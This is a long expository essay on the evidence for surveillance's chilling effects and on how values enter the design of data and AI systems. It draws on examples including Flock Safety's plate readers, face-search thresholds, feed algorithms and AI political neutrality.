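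Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker argue in *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* (2017) that digital surveillance is easier to study with data than informants and infiltration were. Their working paper *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015) tracks weekly Google searches for 282 terms in eleven countries through 2013. Some terms came from the same Homeland Security list, some were potentially embarrassing, and 50 were among the year's most popular. Almost 6,000 online workers each rated how likely one term was to get them into trouble with the US government, a friend or someone else.

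Searches for terms with an above-average risk of getting the user in trouble with the government fell by about two points after the disclosures, on an index where the average term scored 13. In the United States they fell by more than three points. Searches for terms that might cause trouble with a friend fell only in the other ten countries. Marthews and Tucker repeated the analysis as if the disclosures had come in June 2012 and found no effect, so an ordinary summer dip is an unlikely explanation. Few people switched to a more private search engine, as DuckDuckGo, the best known, had only 0.4% as much traffic as Google at the end of 2013.

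The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The working paper puts the fall at roughly 10%, while Penney cites 5% from the same research. A 2014 version found a fall in the United States but not elsewhere, according to *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) on the statistics blog StatsChat. The blog called a report that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration". By 2015 the analysis also showed a fall in other countries. Google publishes only a relative index from 0 to 100, so nobody outside the company can say how many searches people avoided. Marthews runs an advocacy group, according to Wittes (2014) in *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, but the data are public and a sceptic could repeat the work.

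Both studies measured the effect of publicity about surveillance, not of surveillance itself. PRISM had been collecting data from Google since January 2009, but, as with Bentham's prison, surveillance could change people's behaviour only if they knew about it. The absence of a chilling effect therefore doesn't show that a secret programme is harmless.

### Willingness to speak

In January 2015, Elizabeth Stoycheff tested whether surveillance affects what people say in front of others. She showed 255 American adults an invented Facebook post about US airstrikes on the Islamic State and asked how likely they were to comment on it, like it, share it or write a post of their own. About half had first read, three times, that the NSA monitors citizens' online activities. Wayne State University's *Professor Elizabeth Stoycheff dissects how online government surveillance affects social media* summarises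 the experiment.

The reminder made no difference overall or among people who thought most Americans disagreed with them. An effect appeared only when Stoycheff also accounted for whether people thought surveillance was justified. Among those who had read the reminder and approved of surveillance, people were less willing to speak when they felt they were in the minority.

The evidence for this result is weaker than its reputation suggests. Stoycheff randomly assigned the reminder of surveillance, but not people's views on surveillance or their sense of what other Americans thought, and a pattern that depends on all three is fragile in a sample of 255. If the result holds, it would mean that some people who say "I have nothing to hide" avoid saying anything unpopular.

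Penney ran a larger survey, which he describes in Slate's *Whose Speech Is Chilled by Surveillance?* (2017). He asked more than 1,200 American internet users about hypothetical situations, and a notable number said government surveillance would make them less likely to speak or write about certain subjects. But people are not very good at predicting their own behaviour, and asking them about surveillance tends to encourage them to say it matters.

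*Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) measured self-censorship by counting the questions that people declined to answer. In November 2023, Karpa surveyed 5,025 people in Kazakhstan, where the government had put down mass protests the year before. One group read that the government might be able to see what they did online, another read that encryption kept their answers confidential, and a control group read neither statement.

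The surveillance reminder reduced answers to sensitive questions by 3.3 percentage points. The fall was larger for domestic politics (4.2 points) than for geopolitical topics such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Nearly all of the overall fall came from people who followed foreign media, whose answers fell by 6.1 points, compared with 0.9 for everyone else. Karpa thinks this is because they know better which subjects are dangerous. The assurance about encryption had no detectable effect, which suggests that companies may not be able to make up for collecting data by promising to protect it.

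The Kazakh result is more convincing than Stoycheff's because the sample was about twenty times larger and the effect did not depend on a complicated combination of attitudes. But it comes from one questionnaire answered in one sitting, in a country where speaking out can lead to prison. A few sentences in a survey also can't reproduce the experience of living under surveillance. People whom surveillance had already silenced would have been silent in every group.

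*Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, a 2026 article by Festic, Büchi and colleagues, lists several other studies that found little or no effect. In Hong Kong, a survey of 504 people before and after the national security law took effect found no direct chilling effect on what they expressed on Facebook. Opponents of the government were more afraid of the law, but that fear led them to guard their privacy more carefully and take part in politics more. After Germany made platforms remove hate speech, slightly more comments were deleted on ten large Facebook pages, but the number and tone of comments showed no other sign of self-censorship. Perhaps people who care enough to comment are the hardest to frighten. Laws may also affect people differently from surveillance, since a commenter can read a law and comply with it.

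### When a company is watching

In March 2012, Google began to combine the data it held on each user across its services, which made searching less anonymous without any new government programme. Over the first month or two, searches for sensitive topics such as HIV and bankruptcy fell by an estimated 3% to 7% compared with popular neutral ones, and health searches fell the most. This is better evidence of how people feel about companies alone than the reaction to Snowden's documents, because those documents concerned a government that obtained its data from companies.

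That effect is small and possibly brief, and the estimate again relies on Google's relative index. But it followed from a company's decision about linking data, the kind of decision the argument from effects is about. It also shows why "political life" shouldn't mean only elections. Someone who avoids looking up HIV loses access to information because of a decision they had no part in.

Festic and Büchi's team ran the most ambitious recent experiment, with 827 people in German-speaking Switzerland over six weeks in 2023. The researchers told participants that the study was about online news. Every three days, participants received a notification and a news article on a sensitive subject. In a random 70% of cases, both the notification and the article mentioned the collection of people's data. Participants then said whether they would be comfortable sharing an opinion on the subject, looking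 it up or answering a personal question about it.

After the versions that mentioned data collection, people's comfort with sharing an opinion fell by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. The odds that someone was comfortable searching fell by about 13%, and the odds that someone would answer a personal question fell by about 23%. The effects did not clearly differ by age, sex or education.

Each person read both versions at different times, so the comparison does not depend on some people being more anxious than others. However, the articles raised people's sense of being watched by only 0.04 points, which seems too little to explain a fall of 0.17 in their comfort. The two versions also differed in more than surveillance. On one day the control group read about new abortion bans in American states, while the others read about women deleting period-tracking apps because the data might be used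 against them. The article about the apps gave readers a concrete danger to think about as well as surveillance. It also involved both a company and a government, and the women concerned may have little reason to separate the two.

The experiment provides less evidence about lasting effects. People who happened to receive more of the surveillance articles over the six weeks were less comfortable searching, but not significantly less comfortable sharing opinions or disclosing information. However, everyone received roughly the same share of these articles, so the design had little chance of detecting an effect that builds up. Comfort with sharing opinions rose over the six weeks, possibly because people got used to the questions, the surveillance or both.

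The Festic article's review of earlier work shows that evidence from elsewhere on commercial surveillance is mixed. In a survey of 1,202 Swiss internet users, between 20% and 45% said they held back from various online activities because of data collection. But when researchers taught 500 mostly female Austrian students how companies collect data, the students' behaviour did not change significantly. An experiment on advertising found that the effect depended on how the company collected the data, and that Americans were more affected than the Dutch.

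*Development and validation of the chilling effects in media scale* gives a reason to treat these results separately from those about governments. It describes a questionnaire, tested on 415 people, that measures reactions to each kind of surveillance. The reactions overlapped only partly; a person might, for example, hide a political opinion from the police and a pregnancy from advertisers.

### Repression and unrest in China

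Surveillance can protect a government by frightening people and by helping officials find their opponents. Two studies of China test the second possibility. Karpa explains that censorship and the lack of free elections leave an authoritarian government unsure what its citizens really think, so it cannot easily tell whom to win over and whom to repress.

The political scientist Xu Xu argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) that a ruler who can't identify opponents has to buy goodwill from everybody, for instance with public services. In Xu's theory, digital surveillance lets the ruler arrest the few who are dangerous and spend less on the rest. Chinese counties introduced digital surveillance systems at different times, so Xu could compare changes in counties that had them with changes in counties that did not. After the systems arrived, local governments spent more on public security,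 arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods.

The comparison assumes that the counties would have developed in parallel without the surveillance systems. If officials installed the systems first where they expected trouble, arrests might have risen there anyway. The fall in public goods is harder to explain this way, since a worried government without surveillance might spend more to keep people happy.

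In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined local governments' purchasing contracts with records of unrest, and found that officials bought more facial recognition after protests. This makes it difficult to judge whether the technology reduces unrest, because the places with the most cameras also have the most reason to protest. The economists therefore used the weather, which can make people more likely to protest but which the police can't control. Weather that favoured protest led to less unrest in places that had already bought more facial recognition.

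This is a clever way around the problem, but the records of unrest come from news reports, and a government that suppresses protests may also suppress reports of them. Companies that won the contracts also went on to develop more software for both government and commercial customers, and became more likely to export.

These two studies give the best support for the premise that surveillance tools give some people power to interfere with others, not only to know about them. An arrest is a clear case of such interference. The studies offer little support for the premise that a company had an affordable alternative, because they measured what governments bought and did, not what would have happened if a supplier had refused. It is also unclear how far the results apply to countries with independent courts. Karpa cites a 2019 count of more than 75 countries using surveillance tools associated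 with AI, including over half of the advanced democracies, but the police in most of those face more legal limits than the police in China.

### Apple's permission rule

Apple's rule on tracking is a better test of the effect a company's choice can have. Until April 2021, an app on an iPhone could read the phone's advertising identifier unless the owner had found the setting that limited this. Apple then required apps to ask permission first, which reversed the default but left the identifier and the phones unchanged.

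In February 2022 Meta told investors that the change would reduce its revenue that year by about $10 billion. Meta was campaigning against the change when it made this estimate, but a company has little reason to exaggerate bad news to its shareholders. Industry figures for how many people agree to tracking vary widely, partly because some are based on all phones and others only on the people who were asked.

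For *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022), Konrad Kollnig and colleagues compared two versions of each of 1,759 apps from the British App Store, one from before Apple's new rules and one from after. The rules stopped apps from reading the identifier without permission, but the apps contained about as many tracking libraries (ready-made code that sends data to advertising and analytics companies) as before. Many still collected details about the phone that can be combined into a "fingerprint" to recognise it. Some used a company's servers to generate a shared substitute for the identifier, which broke Apple's rules. Apple also exempted companies' tracking within their own services, including its own.

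The default sharply reduced one method of tracking and left others in place. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out that apps would have changed for other reasons, but it is hard to think of another reason they would all lose the identifier at once. The study examined apps, not the data that brokers held or that government agencies could buy from them. Without the identifier, brokers should find it harder to link records of a phone's movements, though an app with permission to use location can still collect it.

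This supports the argument from effects with good evidence that a company can have a workable alternative and that choosing it makes a difference. But Apple kept selling phones, and much of the cost fell on other companies, so the evidence doesn't show that a company dependent on advertising could have afforded the same choice. The rule may have given users power, but it also made Apple the judge of what counts as tracking.

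### Changing what people see

A platform can also affect politics through how it uses data it already has. A feed algorithm selects posts based on what someone has previously read and liked. Experiments can change the algorithm while the company keeps collecting the same data, which separates the effect of using data from the effect of collecting it.

Before the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, for three months. Andrew Guess and colleagues reported the results in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), which analysed more than 20,000 people on each platform. People with the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes,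 knowledge and polarisation did not change significantly.

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues disputed many readers' view that this result suggested the algorithm was harmless. Around the election, Facebook had introduced temporary emergency measures to limit false claims about voter fraud. Because of these measures, the experiment compared a chronological feed with a version of Facebook's algorithm that showed less misinformation than usual.

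The random assignment is still valid despite this objection, so the results still describe the two feeds that people actually had. But they are weaker evidence about Facebook's algorithm in an ordinary month. The episode also shows the company's power, since Facebook was able to change what millions of people saw during an election, and outsiders needed years to work out what this meant for the research.

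*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, published in Nature in 2026, reports an experiment in which Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 active American users of X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. They did not need the company's cooperation, because X already let users choose between the two. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more and moved towards conservative positions on several questions. For example, they became more sceptical of the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. Party allegiance and hostility towards the other party did not change significantly.

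Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, and the researchers found a likely reason. The algorithm showed more conservative posts and fewer from traditional news organisations, and people who used it began to follow conservative activists. They kept following these accounts after the algorithm was off, so the activists' posts still appeared in the chronological feed. If the same thing happens on Facebook, an experiment that only turns an algorithm off, as the 2020 experiment did, will miss effects the algorithm has already had.

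The results could also differ because of the platforms, the year or the participants. Seven weeks is too short to show how long a change of opinion lasts, even if the new accounts stay in the feed. The experiment also doesn't show that anyone at X intended the shift. An algorithm that promotes whatever keeps people reading could favour one side without instructions to do so. But the argument from effects doesn't depend on intention, and X almost certainly knows about the result now. The company already offers a chronological feed as an alternative, but people who have it use the site less, which matters to a business that sells advertising.

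## Where values enter the design of data and AI systems

Apple's permission rule changed a default, and the effects of X's feed algorithm depend on what engineers have set it to promote. Setting a default and choosing what to promote are two of the many decisions that go into a working system. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, explains why builders can't avoid such decisions. No model of the world can include everything, so someone has to decide what to leave out, and that choice depends on what the system is for. A ride-hailing company records its drivers' ratings and fares but probably not whether they are happy, though a trade union would want to know that.

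### The stages of choice

The builder of a data or AI system must restate a problem as something a computer can do. Dougherty (2026), in *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses*, compares this step to a *reduction*, the mathematician's term for converting one problem into another. A company that screens job applicants with software assumes that hiring reduces to sorting people into categories, and the conversion may lose something important. A police force that wants fewer burglaries may buy software that forecasts where the next one will happen. The force will then send a patrol to a street where the council might instead have repaired the lights.

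The builder also has to choose the data. In Rehak's example, air quality readings depend on the sensors' height and whether they stand in parks or beside main roads. Crime data contain only the crimes police learned about. A neighbourhood with more patrols tends to produce more records, and a program trained on those records may send even more patrols there.

Labels sort the data into categories that the system can act on. Number-plate readers compare passing cars with "hotlists" of wanted vehicles. Many American police forces use lists from the FBI, which divides them into topics such as "Stolen Vehicle" and "Missing Person". According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, one widely used list targets immigrants on behalf of ICE (*Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?*, 2026). The list an agency loads determines whose car sets off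 an alert, though the camera works the same way with any list.

The objective is what the system tries to achieve. In machine learning it usually takes the form of a *loss function*, a formula that scores how wrong the model's outputs are, and training adjusts the model to lower the score. Dougherty considers the choice of this formula the point where values enter, because the model preserves what the formula measures and discards the rest. Rehak illustrates this with software that predicts crime hot spots from the type and location of past crimes. If the builder also counts the money lost, the hot spots move to the business and financial districts. (The people who decide what counts as a good answer from a chatbot make a similar choice about political balance.)

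The three remaining stages are setting the decision threshold (the confidence level required before the system acts), choosing the defaults, and writing the rules on access and retention.

In *Equity Bias*, Lockwood (2026) concludes from choices like these that no AI system can be neutral, since all knowledge reflects somebody's position. That may be true, but it doesn't imply that every choice deserves a public argument. Rehak, who also denies that any such system is neutral, gives the example of software that monitors a machine's vibrations and warns that a part is about to fail. Someone had to weigh the cost of spare parts against the cost of a breakdown, but hardly anyone objects to the goal or the method.

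#### Three kinds of bias

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum gave an early and still useful account of how these choices go wrong in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996). They call a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others, and they distinguish three kinds of bias by origin:

- *Pre-existing bias* comes from society or from the builder's own attitudes. A loan program that marks down applicants from poor neighbourhoods repeats what prejudiced bank managers did before it.
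- *Technical bias* comes from the limits of the technology or the way a builder deals with them. Airline booking systems could not fit every flight on one screen, so the ranking formula mattered a great deal, and a formula that kept putting some airlines' flights on later screens cost those airlines bookings.
- *Emergent bias* appears only in use, when the users or the circumstances differ from those the builder had in mind. A cash machine with long written instructions may work well at a university and badly in a district where many people can't read.

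The classification helps because each kind of bias calls for a different check. A builder can look for pre-existing bias in the data before training, but finding emergent bias requires watching the system in use. Applying the word "unfairly" still requires a moral judgement that the classification doesn't supply. Bias is also only one way values enter a system. A network that stores every driver's movements for six months may treat all drivers alike, and so not be biased in this sense, yet still give the police considerably more power over them.

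### Rudner's argument about error

The philosopher Richard Rudner explained why thresholds involve values long before anyone had built a face search. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), he argued roughly as follows:

1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's work.
2. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis about the world.
3. So a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough.
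4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, ethically as well as practically.
5. So scientists make value judgements in the course of doing science, and not only as citizens.

Rudner compared the hypothesis that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Anyone sensible would demand much stronger evidence about the drug, because a mistake could kill people.

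Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept any hypothesis. They can report how probable it is and leave the decision to whoever has to act on it. Rudner had anticipated this objection. He argued that to report that a hypothesis is 95% probable, a scientist must first accept that 95% is the right figure, and could be wrong about that too.

Jeffrey's reply is somewhat persuasive for software. A supplier could show police a score for each photograph and let them decide which to follow up. This would leave most of the judgement to the police, who may be the right people to make it. But a detective can't look at a million scores, so the supplier still has to choose how many photographs to show, and showing only the first twenty sets a kind of threshold.

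### A face search at two thresholds

Suppose that police have a picture of an unknown person and compare it with 1,000,000 photographs. The software gives each comparison a similarity score and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. The average number of false matches in a search is the number of photographs multiplied by the false match rate. With invented but realistic figures, 1,000 searches for people who really are in the database would produce these results:

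| | Strict threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False match rate | 1 in 1,000,000 comparisons | 1 in 100,000 comparisons |
| False matches per search | About 1 | About 10 |
| True matches missed | 5% | 2% |
| People correctly found in 1,000 searches | 950 | 980 |
| People missed in 1,000 searches | 50 | 20 |
| False matches in 1,000 searches | About 1,000 | About 10,000 |

The looser threshold cuts the number of people police are looking for but fail to find from 50 to 20, and raises the number of false matches from about 1,000 to about 10,000. That is about 300 more false matches for each extra person found. The looser threshold is therefore better only if missing someone is more than 300 times as bad as a false match, and choosing between the two thresholds means judging whether it is.

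No threshold is neutral between the two kinds of error, because any change that reduces one increases the other. An engineer who minimises the total number of errors is still making a judgement. Doing so sets *m* at 1, which means that failing to find a kidnapper is no worse than showing a detective one wrong photograph. Making the two error rates equal also implies a value of *m* that nobody would have chosen deliberately.

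The right value of *m* depends on what happens after a match. It can be high if a trained examiner discards most false matches in a few seconds, but should be much lower if officers go straight to someone's house and make an arrest. The supplier may not know which will happen, and it doesn't know how often the person being searched for is in the database. If only half are, the looser threshold finds 15 more people instead of 30 for the same 9,000 false matches, and the break-even value of *m* rises from 300 to 600.

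#### When one group's false match rate is ten times another's

Suppose a minority makes up 10% of the photographs and each of its members is ten times as likely as anyone else to be falsely matched. If the average over the whole database is still 1 in 1,000,000, the strict threshold still produces about 1,000 false matches in 1,000 searches, but about 526 of them fall on the minority, a disparity that can't be seen from the average alone.

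Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka tested face recognition programs for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2019. In one-to-one comparisons, they often found false match rates 10 to 100 times as high for some groups as for others. The gaps varied widely among programs, and in database searches the programs with the smallest gaps were also among the most accurate, so large gaps are not inevitable.

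When a program has such a gap, a single threshold applies the same rule to everyone but exposes the minority to ten times the risk of a mistaken police visit. A stricter threshold for the minority could remove the difference in false matches, but the police would then fail to identify more of its members, including missing children as well as suspects. Better software would reduce both kinds of error, but until it is available, the police have to choose which inequality to accept or stop using the search.

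### Are mathematics and general methods value-free?

An engineer could accept all this about face searches and still say that the underlying mathematics has no values. The same matrix multiplication can be used to recognise a face or a tumour. On this view, values enter only when somebody applies a general method to a particular problem, and the researcher who invented the method made no political choice.

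In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues read 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They recorded, line by line, what each paper presented as a merit. They found 59 such values, and the most common included performance, efficiency and novelty. Only 15% of the papers connected their project to a need in society, and 1% discussed possible harm. The share of papers with an author from a company rose from 24% in the earlier years to 55% in the later ones.

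The counts are good evidence of what these researchers thought worth writing down, but weaker evidence that the methods carry values. A paper can leave out potential harms because its readers expect ten pages of technical argument. The 1% figure also predates 2020, when NeurIPS began asking for statements on broader impact. Birhane and colleagues also argue that the usual ways of defining these values tend to centralise power. For example, measuring performance on enormous datasets favours organisations that can afford them. This argument is plausible, but it relies on interpretation more than the counts do.

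In *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology*, published in Nature in 2025, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri and colleagues examined more than 19,000 papers from the main computer-vision conference and more than 23,000 patents that cited them. They read a sample of 100 papers and 100 patents closely, and searched the full collection for terms associated with surveillance. In the sample, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents involved extracting data about people. The number of papers linked to patents that enable surveillance was five times as high in the 2010s as in the 1990s. Some documents described their task only as detecting "objects" but counted people as objects.

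Part of the fivefold increase came from the growth of computer vision in those years, but among papers with later patents, the proportion linked to surveillance also rose, from about half to more than three-quarters. Two other objections are more serious. The 90% figure doesn't measure surveillance, because data about people include medical scans and images of pedestrians that a car must brake for. Patents may also describe uses that never become products, since lawyers list every use they can think of, and a citation doesn't prove that the invention depended on the paper. The study does show that surveillance is a common and foreseeable application of the field, so a researcher who publishes a better way to track people through a crowd can expect someone to use it for surveillance.

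Dougherty argues against the reply by pointing to mathematical results about fairness and privacy "whose content is essentially ethical". One group of theorems shows that a prediction system usually can't satisfy several popular definitions of fairness at once. People worked on this because they cared about fairness, and they had to decide what to count as fair, but the proofs are valid whether or not someone cares about fairness.

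The reply therefore holds for theorems and for methods so general that their uses have nothing in common. It is weaker for face recognition, which is already a method for telling people apart, and it fails for a finished product with a threshold, a database and a list of authorised users. Even where the reply holds, it concerns only the truth of the result. A university department that spends its budget on tracking crowds has still chosen what to work on, much as the University of California did with the tomato harvester.

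### Flock Safety's settings

Flock Safety, the best-known American supplier of number-plate readers, has publicly changed many of its design choices since 2025. The company operates more than 120,000 readers, according to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026). Flock says that its customers, mostly police forces, own the data and decide who sees them, and that its technology helps solve more than a million crimes a year.

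#### Who can search the cameras

A police force on Flock's network can share its camera data with one other agency at a time, with agencies across its state or, where the law allows, across the country. In 2024 the police in Mountain View, California, were testing the cameras under a policy that barred sharing outside the state. The City of Mountain View's *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026) says Flock turned on nationwide sharing for the city's first camera without police permission. From August to November 2024, several federal agencies searched that camera's data, including two air force bases and two offices of the federal firearms bureau. Flock had kept no records for the period, so it couldn't tell whether the searches had returned any plates. A statewide setting had also opened 29 of the city's 30 cameras to California agencies that the police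 had not approved.

The police chief said the cameras had helped solve crimes, but turned them off in February 2026. "I personally no longer have confidence in this particular vendor," he said in a statement published by the Mountain View Voice (2026). The next day, in an email to California police, Flock Safety (2026) acknowledged that some data had gone out of state and said that its software no longer allowed this, "either deliberately or by mistake". The software now enforced a rule that customers had previously been expected to follow themselves.

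404 Media reported in August 2025 that Customs and Border Protection could search Flock's network directly, and that one police department hadn't realised it was sharing data with the agency. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, then admitted in *Ensuring Local Compliance* (2025) that some of the company's public statements had been inaccurate and that it had not created separate permissions for federal users. Flock paused its federal trials and removed federal agencies from statewide and national searches.

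Flock Safety's *Does Flock Share Data With ICE?* (2026) answers "No" and explains that federal sharing is off by default. The same page lists a completed trial with Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of ICE, from March to May 2025. The answer is about the present, but a reader could easily take it to cover the past as well. ACLU (2025) also questioned how much control customers have, reporting that Flock's standard contract let the company share data for "investigative purposes" even if a department had restricted the data to its own officers.

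In March 2026 Flock reopened its network to federal agencies on new terms, which Langley (2026) describes in *Fewer Victims, Stronger Safeguards*. A local force must first choose to be visible to federal agencies, a federal agency must then ask for access, and the local force must accept. Visibility is off by default, so a force that never changes this setting shares nothing directly with federal agencies.

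Limiting a user's access can't achieve much if someone else with access will run the search, and none of the gates stops a local or state officer from doing so for a federal agency. 404 Media found that thousands of agencies were still sharing their cameras with Florida's wildlife police at the end of January 2026, and that these officers were running searches for ICE. This was before the gates, but after Flock had removed federal agencies from the wider searches.

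A competitor's design shows that a national network was itself a choice. In Roll Call's *Flock cameras draw bipartisan concerns at Senate hearing* (2026), a spokesperson for the camera company Verkada says that it has no such network and that customers can search only their own systems. Flock's network is worth more to a detective chasing a suspect across state lines, which is why Langley defends it. (He and the heads of three other companies declined to testify at the hearing.)

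#### Listening for screams

Flock also sells microphones that detect gunshots. The company's product chief, Baily Quintrell (2026), explains in *How Flock's Audio Detection Works, and the Concerns We Hear Most* that each device analyses sound in stretches of about five seconds and checks it against a list of events, such as gunfire, car crashes and fireworks. If nothing matches, the device discards the sound, apart from occasional scheduled samples for diagnostics. If something matches, it saves the clip and sends an alert. The alert can also bring up cars that nearby plate readers recorded around that time.

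In October 2025 Flock announced that the microphones would also detect "human distress". An advertisement showed police receiving an alert for "screaming", and EFF says the company later changed the word to "distress". Flock tried the feature with a few customers and dropped it in July 2026, after what Quintrell calls careful consideration and community consultation.

This was a choice about labels, one of the stages set out above. Flock could listen for screams with its existing microphones by adding an entry to the list. Guariglia (2026), of the EFF, therefore sees the episode as an example of mission creep, in which a company installs equipment for the worst crimes and then finds further uses for it. Quintrell doesn't dismiss the worry and says the best answer to it is that Flock removed the feature. That reasonably addresses the company's present intentions, but Flock could restore the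 entry as easily as it removed it.

#### The changes of August 2026

By the summer of 2026, newspapers had reported many cases of officers using Flock's license plate readers to track people for personal reasons. The criminologist Ian Adams says in *Flock announces changes amid backlash over its license plate reader network* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC11, that anyone with policing experience could have expected "curiosity searches", since older police databases had the same problem. DeFlock, a group that campaigns against the readers, counted more than 50 agencies or local governments that had cancelled, suspended or rejected contracts or turned off their cameras since January.

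On 13 August, Langley (2026), in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, announced several changes:

| Setting | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Default retention | 30 days | 7 days, with longer storage for evidence in a case |
| Case code for a search | Optional | Compulsory by the end of the year, except in emergencies |
| Software that flags unusual searches | Optional | Compulsory by the end of the year, and it locks the user out |
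| Limits on why outside agencies can search | Filters for immigration and reproductive care | Each city can choose which types of offence to allow |

The new retention period leaves existing customers' periods unchanged. Langley calls those periods "democratically approved", although some customers may just have accepted Flock's old default. The Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm that is suing over the cameras, objects that police can still choose a longer period. The ACLU wants 48 hours but considers seven days a possible improvement, provided the new evidence store keeps only data needed for a particular case.

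Langley justifies the shorter period with an analysis of searches, reporting that officers run over 90% of searches "without a full plate" within a week. If so, convenience probably explains most of the other 23 days, and under Miller's Values-Principle it would be a poor justification for keeping records of everyone's movements. But the figure leaves out searches for a complete plate, which an officer would use to reconstruct a known person's past journeys, and it doesn't measure how many crimes the searches solved.

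The case code turns a request into a demand, on Jenny Davis's scale. The ACLU expects little from it because officers got past an earlier filter by typing "investigation" or even "hehehe" as their reason. A case code should be somewhat better, since an auditor can look up the case and see whether the search had anything to do with it, but someone has to do the looking. The software that flags unusual searches has the same problem as any other threshold. Langley cites the arrests of several officers as a sign that it works, and the ACLU replies that nobody knows how many officers it misses. (Palantir's audit logs raise the same question about who reads them.)

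Flock also sets a threshold for reading plates. Its software withholds alerts when the confidence score for a plate is too low, which spares some innocent drivers but lets some stolen cars go by. Langley reports fewer than nine "human-reported" errors per million alerts. That rate would be excellent if people reported every error, but a driver whom police stop and release may never learn that a camera was the cause. The rate also excludes stolen cars missed because the software withheld an alert.

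#### The partnership with Ring

In 2025, Flock and Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, planned to let Ring's customers send footage to police through Flock. In February 2026, Ring's Super Bowl ad showed how a feature called Search Party could use a network of doorbells to find a lost dog. Many viewers wondered whether it could also be used to find people, and within days the two companies cancelled their plan.

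Ring dropped its planned integration with Flock after a public reaction against Search Party, but kept Search Party, the feature that had alarmed people. Fortune's *Amazon’s Ring decides maybe partnering with a police surveillance firm* (2026) points out that Search Party had nothing to do with Flock. In a statement quoted by The Republic, Ring said the integration would take "significantly more time and resources than anticipated" and had never launched, so Flock received no customers' videos. The timing suggests that the public reaction mattered, although neither company has said so.

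### Value-sensitive design

Flock usually changed its settings after the damage to its reputation. *Value-sensitive design*, a method that Batya Friedman and colleagues have developed since the 1990s, asks builders to think about values from the start. It combines three kinds of work, and builders return to each of them as a project develops:

- Conceptual work identifies who is affected and which values are at stake. It includes *indirect stakeholders*, who never use the system but feel its effects. For a plate reader, police are the direct stakeholders and drivers the indirect ones.
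- Empirical work finds out what these people think and do, through interviews, surveys or experiments.
- Technical work examines which values a given design supports or obstructs, and looks for a better one.

Friedman and colleagues applied the method to a camera in *The Watcher and the Watched* (2006). They put a high-definition camera above a university plaza and showed the live picture on large screens in windowless offices. They surveyed 750 people walking through the plaza and interviewed 120 others, some in the offices and some outside. Most people thought they were entitled to some privacy even in a public place. More women than men had concerns, and the women raised them whether they were watching or being watched. A team that had consulted only the office workers, or mostly men, would have underestimated the objections.

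The same approach could have helped Flock. Interviews with drivers would probably have revealed that many cared who else could search the data, and a test with a few police departments might have shown that their staff didn't understand the sharing settings. Both would have cost less than losing a city's contract.

In *What Values in Design?* (2011), the philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits pointed out that designers can use value sensitive design to discover which values people hold, but they need an ethical theory to establish which should prevail. If most drivers want their records deleted within a day and most detectives want to keep them for a month, the designer still has to choose how long to keep them. A compromise of two weeks would also be a judgement, and not obviously a fair one, since the drivers never agreed to take part.

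Another weakness is that the company usually runs the consultation and decides what to do with the results. Drivers don't buy plate readers, so a company can listen to them carefully and still build what police departments will pay for. The designers may also lose control of the product after the sale. Dayton, Ohio, stopped using its Flock cameras and covered them with black rubbish bags after apparently sharing data for immigration enforcement by accident. According to a 404 Media report quoted in Cushing (2026) on Techdirt, the police weren't sure whether the cameras were still active, and the city didn't seem to know whether it was allowed to take them down.

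## What neutrality could mean for a company or an AI model

Even if engineers can't keep values out of a product, the company that runs it can still promise to behave neutrally. That promise is about conduct, whereas the value-neutrality thesis is about tools. AI companies make both kinds of claim. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) quotes the Chinese company DeepSeek as stating that "the technology itself is neutral" and that risks come from its use. It also reports that xAI describes its chatbot, Grok, as an attempt at a "politically neutral" system. Grok could be politically neutral even if DeepSeek is wrong about technology in general.

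### Aim, treatment and effect

Political philosophers worked out the main distinctions while arguing about whether a state should stay neutral between its citizens' religions and ideas of a good life. Three senses matter here:

- *Neutrality of aim* means not intending to favour a side. John Rawls described it when he wrote that a state should do nothing intended to promote one comprehensive view of life over another, a passage quoted by Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*.
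- *Neutrality of treatment* means applying the same rule to every side. Alan Patten defends a version of this, in which the state offers the same help, or the same hindrance, to each way of life.
- *Neutrality of effect* means leaving every side equally well off. Joseph Raz took liberal neutrality in roughly this way. Will Kymlicka replied that liberals needn't promise so much. In his view, the state only has to avoid justifying its actions by claiming that one way of life is better than another, which is closer to neutrality of aim.

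A state that exempts all religious buildings from tax applies the same rule to every religion and may not intend to favour any of them. But a church with cathedrals gains far more than a sect that meets in living rooms.

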